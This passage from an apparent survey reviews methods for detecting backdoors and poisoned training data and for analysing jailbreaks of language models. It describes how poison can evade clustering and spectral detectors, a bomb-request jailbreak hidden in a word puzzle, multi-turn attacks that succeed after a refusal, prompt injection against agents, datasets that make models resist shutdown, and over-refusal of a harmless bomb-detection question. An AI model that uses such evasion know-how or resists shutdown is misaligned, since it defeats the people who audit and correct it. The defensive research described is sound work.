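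*Activation clustering* trains the network on the untrusted data and records each training example's activations in the last hidden layer. For each class, it reduces the activations to ten dimensions and uses k-means to divide them into two clusters. Because k-means produces two clusters even if the class is clean, a further test is needed to determine whether either one is poisoned.

The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster, then use the new network to classify its examples. The method considers the cluster poisoned if fewer examples receive their original training label than receive the most common other label.

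Chen and colleagues applied this to film reviews. They had added a nonsense signature to positive reviews, labelled them negative and inserted them into the training data. The method divided the reviews labelled negative into clusters of 4,798 and 479. A new network, trained without the 479, classified 95% of them as positive and 5% as negative. The ratio is 5/95, or about 0.05, so the cluster is poisoned. (The paper prints a ratio of 0.01, which doesn't match its percentages but leads to the same conclusion.)

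A person can then check the result. For text, the method lists the main topics of each cluster. The large cluster's words included "bad" and "dull", while the small one's included "good", "fun" and the signature. For images, the method shows a mosaic of the cluster's pictures and their average. One mosaic of supposed speed-limit signs consisted of stop signs with a sticker.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. Accuracy was 100% on the traffic signs and film reviews. The method also worked when the researchers combined sevens, eights and nines into one class, even though k-means might have separated the digits instead. They suggest that training does little to make a network learn differences within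 a class, but does make it distinguish the poison's original class from the target class.

Two tests that take less computation were less reliable. One flags a cluster that is much smaller than the other, but some clean classes also split 30 to 70. The other uses the silhouette score, which should be higher if the class really contains two groups. The scores overlapped, with poisoned classes ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones reaching 0.11. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

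### One direction instead of two clusters

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which the poisoned examples stand out. For each class, their method subtracts the average embedding r̄ from every embedding rᵢ and finds the direction v with the most variance, which is the first direction of PCA. Each example's outlier score is

τᵢ = (v · (rᵢ − r̄))².

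The method removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. It removes 1.5 times as many examples as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned, and does this in every class because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose.

Suppose a class has nine clean images and one poisoned one, and each embedding has two numbers. The first number describes ordinary variation. It is −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 for the clean images, and 0 for the poisoned one. The second number responds to the trigger. It is 0 for the clean images and 10 for the poisoned one. The average embedding is (0, 1). The variance is 2 in the first dimension and 9 in the second, so v points along the second. Each clean image scores (0 − 1)² = 1, and the poisoned one scores (10 − 1)² = 81.

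If the network responds to the trigger with a value of 3 instead of 10, the variance in the second dimension falls to 0.81, and v points along the first dimension instead. The poisoned image then scores 0, while four clean images score 4. The method would remove clean images and keep the poisoned one, even though the second dimension still separates the poisoned image from the clean ones perfectly. PCA hid the errors in the eight-image example for the same reason.

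Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poisoned and clean averages are far enough apart. If p is the poisoned share of the class and the variance of each group is at most σ² in every direction, a squared distance of 6σ²/p is enough. The distance is about 7.7σ for p = 10% and about 11σ for p = 5%, so the condition gets harder to meet as the attacker uses less poison. The method may still succeed at shorter distances, as in the first version of the example.

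The researchers tested it on CIFAR10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The table shows four of the backdoors they planted with 250 images. Attack success is how often the model gave the attacker's label to test images with the trigger.

| Attacker's label | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
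|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% |

The better the network had learned the backdoor, the fewer poisoned images were missed, and the other four backdoors in the main results also fit this pattern. This makes sense because a network that relies heavily on the trigger will represent it strongly. Even the 57 remaining poisoned images were too few to preserve the backdoor after retraining. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%, so discarding some clean images did little harm.

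### When the poison doesn't stand apart

Both methods depend on a separation between poisoned and clean data that the attacker may be able to reduce. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on poisoned images whose embeddings were close to those of clean ones. The researchers specified which class to search, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let the method flag 135. Random selection would have caught about 17 of the poisoned images, but in most of the tests the method caught none. The poisoned images must therefore have looked more typical of the class than many clean ones.

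*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models of program code succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. At that share, the guarantee of Tran and colleagues would require a distance of more than 24σ.

Clean data can also look poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggers, and that many clean sets scored among the highest. The triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained models, so this was a harder test than the one activation clustering was designed for. But the clean sets' high scores would cause false alarms in any setting.

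Looking at the images may not reveal the poisoning either. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They did no better than chance, even though the researchers had told them what triggers typically look like. The mosaic of stop signs was convincing because the stickers were visible and the labels were obviously wrong. If the triggers were invisible and the labels plausible, a mosaic of poisoned images would look like any other part of the class.

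Defenders have responded with methods that use other evidence. *SAGE* (2026) compares the training data with verified examples that the attacker hasn't touched. Somebody has to collect these examples, though, and activation clustering was attractive partly because it needs no trusted data. Security Boulevard's *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2026), which reproduces the summary of a security paper, lists the need for clean data among the main weaknesses of existing detectors, along with sensitivity to the poisoning rate and the type of trigger.

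### Reading a language model's training data

Most recent interactive tools for poisoned data are small or educational. GraphLeak, an open-source web tool presented in *Poison in the Wires* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025), lets users compare poisoned and clean datasets as networks. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2025) offers a browser playground where users can plant backdoors and defend against them. But these backdoors are built into the network's design, so inspecting training data would not reveal them. *BackdoorBench* (2024) is more of a research toolkit, with 18 analysis tools that include t-SNE and UMAP maps and a display of how much a trigger changes each neuron's activation.

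Developers often *fine-tune* an existing language model, training it further on a smaller dataset. The examples in this dataset have no class labels to group them by. A defender can read them, but may not be able to predict how they will affect the model.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether people can predict how a fine-tuning dataset will affect a model by reading samples from it. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples from several datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, which is that high because many datasets cause more than one of the behaviours. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time.

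These figures should be compared with a stricter baseline. In the study, 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it did not name the behaviour a dataset was designed to cause. When only the designed behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The model still did much better than the researchers, but people could learn very little from reading the data. Others can try the same task in an online explorer of the datasets.

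An auditor can detect more attacks by testing the model as well as reading its training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the fine-tuning data and the model before and after training. The test included five harmless fine-tuned models and eight attacks whose individual training examples looked harmless enough to pass a content filter. At a false positive rate of 1%, the agent detected 23.1% of the attacks when it could only view the data, and 56.2% when it could use all its tools, which included questioning both models and running code.

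At a false positive rate of 1%, the agent's detection rate dropped from 56.2% to 4.2% when it could not run code. At a false positive rate of 5%, the two versions scored almost the same, 60.1% and 59.5%. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm, and a single audit can change the result. Access to the models probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

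### Poison that needs clean data

An auditor may find nothing even after training a model on the suspicious examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 lists that contained no German. A second copy of the model fine-tuned on just these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

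The extra training steps did not cause this, since training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions also eliminated the effect, as did removing the names.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the training data don't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to connect German with the task, which is the stronger signal, and the connection has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

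L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity of their tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists connecting German with the task and with the name. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. The model leaves some things out. For example, it can't explain why one language model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

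The effect also occurs outside number lists. In an image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits the attacker had never poisoned. In another experiment, the poisoned examples paired a prompt telling an assistant to care only about passing with answers that gamed its grading criteria. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed near that of the untrained model. These figures are each run's highest rates during training, so they may be somewhat inflated. The language models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the researchers built the datasets to study the effect.

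An auditor could expose the 5,000 suspicious lists by removing them all from the mixture and retraining, because the backdoor would disappear. The best test in activation clustering also removes a whole group. Removing one list at a time would reveal almost nothing, since thousands of similar ones would remain. Training on the suspicious lists alone would wrongly clear them.

The auditor still has to suspect the right group and test the model with the right name. An embedding map might well show the prompts from Michael as a cluster, but prompts from Alice could form one too. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from different sources, but they have not yet tested this.

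### Looking for the backdoor in the model

If the danger depends on the whole mixture of training data, an auditor can examine what the model learned from it. *Model diffing* compares a fine-tuned model with the original and doesn't require the training data. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a small language model and tested several versions of model diffing on them. One version subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. The best version placed a word related to the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

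The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to pick it out from the lists. As a control, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a word, but not that the word sets off a backdoor.

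Other methods look for the backdoor in the model's activations. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found directions that represent a backdoor and used them to remove it from the model. This is good causal evidence, but the researchers needed to know how the trigger worked. *LLM Forensics* (2026) released sparse autoencoders for locating triggers inside language models and tested them on backdoors that switch the output language. Such tools may not help an auditor who starts with no idea of the trigger. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, found that a new tool does not automatically make an AI auditor more effective.

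An attacker can also train a model to evade a particular comparison. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave like the original on ordinary text, methods that compare activations or outputs largely failed, while those that compare weights still worked. Other changes hid the backdoor from weight comparisons but not from activation or output comparisons. An auditor would therefore need to compare weights as well as activations or outputs, and test every candidate trigger in a prompt to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

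## Inspecting jailbreaks of language models

A developer investigating a jailbreak usually has both the prompt and the model's reply, whereas a backdoor's trigger is secret. The developer still has to find out which part of the prompt got past the model's safety training, and how. Some tools analyze large collections of prompts and replies, and others analyze the model's internals. Researchers tested most of these tools on models that have since been replaced, so the specific weaknesses they found are mainly of historical interest.

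### Which parts of a prompt matter

A jailbreak consists of sentences, so an analyst can remove one and see whether the rest still works. *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool built around this idea. It takes a set of forbidden questions and a set of templates, the texts that attackers wrap around a question. It puts every question into every template and sends each resulting prompt to the target model, several times if the user wishes.

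GPT-4 then sorts the replies into four categories: full refusal, where the model declines everything; partial refusal, where it declines the question but follows harmless instructions or offers ethical advice; partial compliance, where it gives forbidden content with a warning; and full compliance, where it gives that content without a warning. A grid of pie charts shows the results for each template and question. Users can check the labels on a t-SNE map of the replies, where a reply labelled as a refusal in the middle of a cluster of compliant replies may be mislabelled. They can correct individual labels or add criteria in plain language, and GPT-4 sorts the replies again.

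These corrections improved GPT-4's accuracy. On 400 replies labelled by experts, it chose the right category for 321 (80.25%) with the default criteria and for 361 (90.25%) with extra criteria and four labelled examples per question. Some of the errors may be harmless, since confusing a full refusal with a partial one doesn't change an attack's success rate. But GPT-4 also sometimes failed to recognise adult content as forbidden, which makes the target model look safer than it is. The higher accuracy applies only to questions for which someone has supplied examples.

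To compare the parts of a template, the software divides it into components of eight types, such as a scene introduction, a character description or a rule about the output. It then creates variants that delete a component, rephrase it or switch it for another type, and tests each variant on the same questions. In a case study on GPT-3.5, an expert who had helped design the tool found that nearly half the attacks succeeded, and that success depended more on the template than on the question. For a strong role-play template, deleting or switching the character description reduced success much more than changing any other component.

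This is direct evidence about the model's behaviour, because the expert changed the prompt and measured the result. It is weaker evidence that the description's content matters, because such descriptions can take up much of the template, so deleting one removes a lot of text. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that deletion can make a prompt incoherent. Deleting the same number of words elsewhere would be a useful control.

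The tool's evidence about single words is weaker. It calculates a keyword's performance as an average over the prompts that contain it, weighted by how important the word is in each. If a word has an importance of 0.3 in a prompt that gets full compliance 80% of the time, and 0.1 in one that gets it 20% of the time, its score for full compliance is

(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.65.

The word may have nothing to do with this success, because every word in a strong template gets some of the credit. A word's position in the display is also ambiguous. Each corner of a square stands for one category of reply, and the word is placed at the weighted average of the corners. It lands in the centre if its prompts produce all four categories equally often or if they are split evenly between two opposite corners.

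### Finding attempts in conversation logs

JailbreakLens needs a collection of known jailbreaks, but attackers may not share prompts that work. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore built *JailbreakHunter* to search records of real conversations. They used two public datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations) and WildChat (more than half a million). Both include labels from OpenAI's moderation software, which flags harmful text. For comparison, the tool also loads 666 jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected.

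The user first filters the conversations, for example by model, language or type of harmful content. The tool computes one embedding from all the user messages in each remaining conversation, then uses UMAP to place the conversations and the known jailbreaks on one map. As in *WizMap*, labels describe the squares of the map. The colour of a square's border shows its attack success rate, which is the share of its conversations in which the moderation software flagged at least one model reply.

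Opening a conversation shows a summary with one row per turn. Each row shows whether the moderation software flagged the user's message or the model's reply, and how similar the user's message is to the closest known jailbreak. Another view lists the five most similar known jailbreaks and highlights any shared text. A flagged reply to a message that resembles none of them may indicate a new jailbreak method.

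One expert filtered for flagged English conversations with GPT-4, which left 399. In one square of the map, 25 of 28 conversations counted as successful attacks, and many of the users' messages began similarly. The method was missing from the tool's list of 666 known jailbreaks, so the expert planned to add it to future safety tests. A web search then showed that the paper introducing the dataset had already described the method. Finding this gap in the list is still useful to a defender.

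The expert's filter kept only flagged conversations, so the map omitted any attempt that the model refused without triggering a flag. The success rate of 25 in 28, or 89%, therefore doesn't show that the method usually worked. If another 472 attempts had failed this way, the true rate would be 25/500, or 5%. VISLIX's display has the same problem because it shows errors but not correct answers.

Another expert searched WildChat for conversations in which the model first refused and later produced flagged content, and found 503. In some, the model eventually complied with a prompt it had already refused. A safety test that sends each prompt only once would miss this weakness, so the expert recommended adding follow-up messages to such tests. This is probably the more valuable finding, because it applies to how developers test models and not just to one prompt.

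Eight of the nine experts who tried JailbreakHunter agreed that it made jailbreaks easy to identify. The experts gave it 68.7 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is about average for software. Jin and colleagues did not measure how many jailbreaks the tool misses. The tool depends on the moderation software to detect harmful replies, and a single jailbreak attempt in a long, otherwise ordinary conversation may barely affect the conversation's position on the map.

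### Following rounds of attack and defence

Developers also create their own attacks to find weaknesses before anyone else does, a practice called *red teaming*. *AdversaFlow* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows a model through many rounds of automated red teaming and repair. In each round, a "red" model rewrites harmful requests from a database, the target model answers them, and a third model scores the answers. The software replaces the worst answers with refusals, trains the target model further on these refusals, and adds the requests that prompted those answers to the database for later rounds. Both the red model and the target were versions of Llama 2.

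Coloured bands show how the answers shift between six levels of toxicity, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. Zooming in on a round shows which types of request led to each level. A separate display tracks a fixed set of test requests through all the rounds, and line charts compare safety with accuracy on general questions.

The tool also ranks requests by how much the model's answers fluctuate. If lₙ is the toxicity level in round n, the fluctuation is

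Σ |lₙ − lₙ₋₁|.

A request with levels 0, 5, 0 and 0 scores 5 + 5 + 0 = 10, which suggests that the model's refusals are unreliable. But a request with levels 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores 0, the same as one that the model always refuses, so an analyst who looks only at the top of this ranking will miss the requests that the model never learned to refuse.

An expert who had not helped design the tool used it to balance the training. By round 20, the database had accumulated many "malicious uses" requests, and the model had become much better at refusing them. Most of the remaining toxic answers were to requests for private or sensitive information, so he increased that type's share and reduced the share of malicious uses. After further training, he chose the model from round 25. Its accuracy on general questions was slightly above 50%, down from an earlier 53%.

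Deng and colleagues tested each version of the model on 384 requests from another dataset. Attacks succeeded 87.2% of the time on the original model, 48.7% after 20 automatic rounds, 48.4% after 25, and 44.3% on the expert's version. The automatic training therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Attacks succeeded on about 15 fewer requests with the expert's version than with automatic training alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a single training run.

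It is also unclear whether the expert's reasoning produced the gain. The test set contained only three requests for private or sensitive information, and attacks succeeded on two of them with or without his changes. About 13 of the 15 additional refusals were of discriminatory or otherwise offensive requests, which he had not singled out at that stage. Reducing the emphasis on malicious uses may have helped with the other types of request in general, but the experiment can't confirm this.

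### A harmfulness probe at every layer

AdversaFlow can show that a model has started to refuse a request, but not what changed inside the model. Deng and colleagues thought that displays of a model's internals might be less relevant to security specialists, who mostly devise attacks and focus less on explaining them. Several of the same researchers later helped build such a display. In *NeuroBreak* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that the security experts they worked with increasingly wanted to understand the mechanisms behind a failure.

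A language model's embedding of the text so far at a given layer is called its hidden state, h. NeuroBreak trains a separate linear probe on the hidden states of each layer. The probe estimates

P(harmful) = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (1, 1), the sum is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. The arrow w points in the direction in which the predicted harmfulness rises fastest.

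Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on 3,600 jailbreak prompts and tested them on 400 others. Accuracy ranged from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. All these prompts come from attacks, so the probes presumably predict whether an attack will produce a harmful reply, rather than just distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones.

An unrelated paper also called *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that jailbreaks shift a model's representations towards those of safe prompts, whereas in NeuroBreak successful jailbreaks move towards the harmful side. These findings can both be true if the other paper's direction describes how strongly the model represents the request as harmless, while NeuroBreak's describes how harmful the reply will be. An analyst therefore needs to know what a probe's training labels meant before interpreting its direction.

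### A map with the probe as its axis

NeuroBreak offers a PCA map of the hidden states, but PCA may discard the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, as it did with the errors in the eight-image example. A second map therefore uses the probe's direction as its horizontal axis. A prompt's position along this axis is w · h / ‖w‖. In the example above, ‖w‖ = 5, so the prompt is at 7/5 = 1.4. The probe's decision boundary, where w · h = 5, is a vertical line at 5/5 = 1. The vertical axis shows the direction with the most variance after the software removes the horizontal component.

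Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts on the map out of the probes' training data, so a clear separation there is real evidence. Otherwise, this axis, like the custom axes in *Embedding Projector*, could show a separation that isn't real. Each hidden state in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the study's main model, has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe could almost certainly separate its 3,600 training prompts even if their labels were random.

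Another view shows how the probes' outputs change across the layers. Two coloured bands, one for successful attacks and one for failed ones, show the median and spread at each layer. In the first case study, the bands were close together in the early layers and separated in the middle of the network. The expert concluded that a decisive safety mechanism emerges there. This may be right, but the early probes are also less accurate, which would make the bands overlap more. The early layers may already contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

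### Four types of neuron

To explain the separation, NeuroBreak looks at individual neurons. It uses gradients to estimate which neurons matter most when the model refuses a jailbreak, and leaves out those that matter most for ordinary tasks.

Each neuron has a list of output weights, v. For a given prompt it also has an activation, m, and it adds m × v to the hidden state. NeuroBreak describes the neuron with two numbers. The *weight alignment*

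S = v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

measures whether the output weights point towards or away from the harmful direction, and stays the same for every prompt. The *contextual contribution*

A = m × (v · w) / ‖w‖

measures how far the neuron actually pushes the hidden state in the harmful direction on one prompt.

An invented neuron has v = (−2, −1) and the same w = (3, 4) as before. The product v · w is −6 − 4 = −10, and the length of v is √5, so S = −10 / (√5 × 5) ≈ −0.89. The neuron has what Zhang and colleagues call a benign character. If its activation is 0.5, A = 0.5 × (−10/5) = −1. Adding the neuron's output to the hidden state in the example would move that state from 1.4 to 0.4 on the map, across the boundary, and lower the probability of harm from 0.88 to 0.05.

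On another prompt, the activation might be −0.5, so A = +1 and the same neuron pushes the hidden state in the harmful direction. Neurons in Llama models can reverse direction between prompts in this way, unlike the ReLU neurons in image classifiers.

| Alignment S | Activation m | Contribution A | NeuroBreak's name for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Harmfulness enhancement |
| − | − | + | Benign suppression |
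| + | − | − | Harmfulness suppression |
| − | + | − | Benign enhancement |

The invented neuron changes from benign enhancement to benign suppression. Since A = m × ‖v‖ × S, a neuron behaves against its character exactly when its activation is negative. Zhang and colleagues instead describe character and behaviour as independent dimensions, with the context overriding a neuron's tendency in the mixed types. The four types are still useful because they show which neurons change type between prompts, but "suppression" does not mean that another component has blocked the neuron.

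The display arranges the neurons in a ring, with a section for each type. Lines connect these neurons to earlier ones that strongly influence them, as measured by gradients. The user can also compare two sets of prompts, and the display marks the neurons whose contribution changes sign. When the experts switched off groups of neurons, the results supported the view that some of them contribute to refusals, although a group's effect in one layer did not always match its effect across the whole network.

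### Using the analysis to strengthen a model

In the second case study, a security researcher who had not helped build the system compared the most harmful successful attacks with attacks the model had resisted. He found neurons whose contribution changed from benign to harmful, and called them *reversal neurons*. When he gave these neurons and their connected predecessors more weight during further safety training, the model better resisted all five types of attack in the study.

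It also refused substantially more harmless requests, a problem called *over-refusal*. This may be partly because the training examples paired successful jailbreaks with standard refusals. The researcher then divided the reversal neurons by character and trained a model emphasising each group. Emphasising those with a benign character led to more over-refusal than emphasising those with a harmful character, so he chose the harmful group.

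Zhang and colleagues compared this guided strategy with several others on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 500 prompts (100 for each type of attack) for analysis and training, and a separate 500 for evaluation. A uniform version tuned the same neurons as the guided one, about 0.2% of the model's parameters, but gave them all equal weight. The other methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA (a common way of training a small number of added parameters) and RSN-Tune, an automatic method that also selects neurons.

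The guided version performed best overall on safety and general ability. Full fine-tuning also made attacks much less successful, but lowered the score on general tasks from 0.61 to 0.58. LoRA preserved general ability, but two types of attack still succeeded 16% and 14% of the time. RSN-Tune scored 0.62 on general tasks but was less resistant to the more advanced attacks. The uniform version was relatively weak against one type of attack, especially when harmless-looking wording or humour hid the intent.

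The most informative comparison is between the guided and uniform versions, which differ only in how much weight each neuron receives. It suggests that the researcher's observation about reversal neurons was useful. A program could now apply the same rule to other models without anyone looking at the display, so the display's main contribution was helping someone find the rule.

The test has some weaknesses. The case studies used the evaluation prompts as well as the analysis prompts, so results on the evaluation prompts may have influenced the choice of strategy. The two sets also contain the same five types of attack, at least three of which place a template in front of the request. If the same templates occur in both sets, the test mainly measures resistance to familiar attacks.

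The final comparison didn't measure over-refusal either. Its general tasks covered common sense, science and reading comprehension, and a model could do well on these while refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. The guided version caused less over-refusal than the alternative emphasis, but it isn't clear how its over-refusal compares with that of full fine-tuning or LoRA.

### What a single direction leaves out

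NeuroBreak treats harmfulness as one direction per layer, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models represent several kinds of harm in different directions. Suppose one kind corresponds to (1, 0), another to (0, 1), and the probe finds the direction between them, (1, 1). A neuron with output weights (1, −1) has zero alignment with the probe's direction, so it appears to have no effect on harmfulness. But when its activation is positive, it increases the first kind of harm and reduces the second. Rotating the probe slightly would also make the alignment positive or negative, which would change the neuron's type.

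Neurons with several functions cause a related problem. The same neuron may contribute to refusals, polite phrasing and answers about chemistry, but its type describes at most its main role in relation to the probe. Leaving out the neurons that matter most for ordinary tasks makes training less likely to harm performance on those tasks, but it also hides any of these neurons that are important for safety. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their selection as a list of priorities for intervention, not a complete account of the model's safety. They suggest that future work use more specific features instead of neurons.

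### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* already use features in place of neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a second network, the *replacement model*, which uses 30 million features to reproduce what Haiku's neurons compute. Only a few of these features are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by reading text that activates it.

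For a single prompt, the software draws a graph with active features as nodes and their effects on one another as connections. It takes the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, directly from Haiku and does not explain them. Where the features fail to reproduce Haiku's activations, *error nodes* supply the difference. The software then removes nodes and connections that contribute little to the output. In an interactive interface, analysts can follow paths through the graph and group related features.

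For example, when given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

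Such tests are essential because a graph describes the replacement model and may not be accurate for the original. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that introduces the method, also develops ways to validate the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The convincing examples of pathways in image classifiers may also be selected successes, but few of their developers report how often their methods succeed.

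### A refusal for an unexpected reason

One published example is a partly successful jailbreak in which a word puzzle disguised a request for bomb-making instructions. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, Haiku tends to refuse when it connects the topic of bombs with making one, but may answer if it recognises only the topic. Once it had begun to comply, it continued partly because of the pressure to keep its sentence grammatical.

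The follow-up examined an unsuccessful version of the jailbreak, which spelled out the word "bomb" as separate letters. The graph suggested that the model's refusal had little to do with making a bomb. Features for the word "bomb" led to features for harmful requests, with almost no contribution from the verb. The researchers had expected this version to fall between the successful jailbreak and a direct request.

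If that was right, Haiku should refuse even when the verb was harmless. The researchers changed the request to ask how to *detect* a bomb, and Haiku still refused, saying that it does not give advice about creating explosives. Haiku gave a helpful answer to an ordinary question about detecting bombs, but refused the same question when the word "bomb" was spelled out. The graph had led the researchers to a case of over-refusal that they had not been looking for, and they could confirm it without the graph.

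The graph did not explain why the spelling mattered. When the researchers traced the features for harmful requests backwards, they mostly reached error nodes. If such a feature received an input of 1 from the word "bomb", 0.5 from the verb and 3.5 from error nodes, 70% of its input would be unexplained, even if the rest of the graph looked clear. The researchers speculate that Haiku had learned in training to refuse text that resembles known jailbreaks, but found no direct evidence.

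They also found that some feature labels could mislead readers. One feature in the public display seemed to respond specifically to requests to make a bomb, because the passages shown for it came from a narrow dataset. When the researchers wrote their own examples, an unrelated username containing the letters "bomb" activated it more strongly than any passage in the display. Dataset examples for image neurons have the same weakness, and in both cases analysts should test labels on inputs that the dataset lacks.

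### Larger models, open tools and agents

Researchers outside Anthropic have adopted related methods. In *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues identified circuits in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model responsible for compliant answers to jailbreaks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) use pairs of graphs to diagnose a model's vulnerabilities, much as AEVis compares the pathways of an original image and its attacked version. The security company Zenity Labs points readers to a web page for creating graphs without installing anything, and describes interventions as the way to check hypotheses drawn from a graph.

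The main difficulty with larger models is deciding where to look. NeuroBreak runs on a model with 70 billion parameters, where a short round of targeted training took about a minute, compared with 40 to 55 seconds for the eight-billion-parameter version. But an analyst has to examine the network layer by layer, and one expert warned that a single layer of a larger model could contain too many safety neurons to display clearly. Another suggested that the system recommend layers and neurons to inspect. The comparison of defenses covered only the smaller model, so it is not known whether the rule about reversal neurons holds for larger ones.

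Agents can cause harm through their actions as well as their text. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent may then send a harmful email or delete a file. Feng and colleagues suggest that JailbreakLens could be extended to prompt injections. However, its four categories describe only replies, and JailbreakHunter counts an attack as successful only if moderation software flags the model's text. Either tool could record an attack as failed when the agent gives a harmless reply but carries out the attacker's instructions. A version for agents would need to record each action and the document or message that prompted it.

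## Testing whether these tools identify real causes and help their users

The story of the panda's missing ear involves three separate claims. The first is that the display is faithful to the model, meaning that the feature map responds to ears and the attack lowered its activation. The second is that the loss of the ear caused the wrong answer. The third is that the expert understood the attack better with AEVis than he would have without it. A display could correctly show that an ear detector had stopped responding even if the network would have answered "monkey" anyway. A tool could also identify the true cause without helping a developer any more than a folder of misclassified images would.

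Showing that a tool is faithful to the model, identifies real causes and helps its users requires different evidence for each claim. To test faithfulness, researchers compare the display with the model's behaviour on inputs that were not used to create the display. To test a suspected cause, they change it and see whether the failure disappears. To test usefulness, they have people do the same task with and without the tool, choosing a task for which the researchers know the right answers.

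### When a neuron's picture misleads

Tools often label a neuron with a synthetic picture that strongly activates it. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks in which these pictures are unrelated to how the neurons respond to photographs.

Their *fooling circuit* relies on the fact that synthetic pictures start as random noise and never look much like photographs, so a small classifier can tell them apart. Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts, and the classifier's output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. The circuit combines them into a new neuron,

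A = max(D − kE, 0) + max(F − k(1 − E), 0),

where k is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8 and D = 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 8, so A responds exactly as the feather neuron does. While software is synthesising a picture for A, however, E is 0 and only the first term can rise above zero. The result is a picture of a doughnut.

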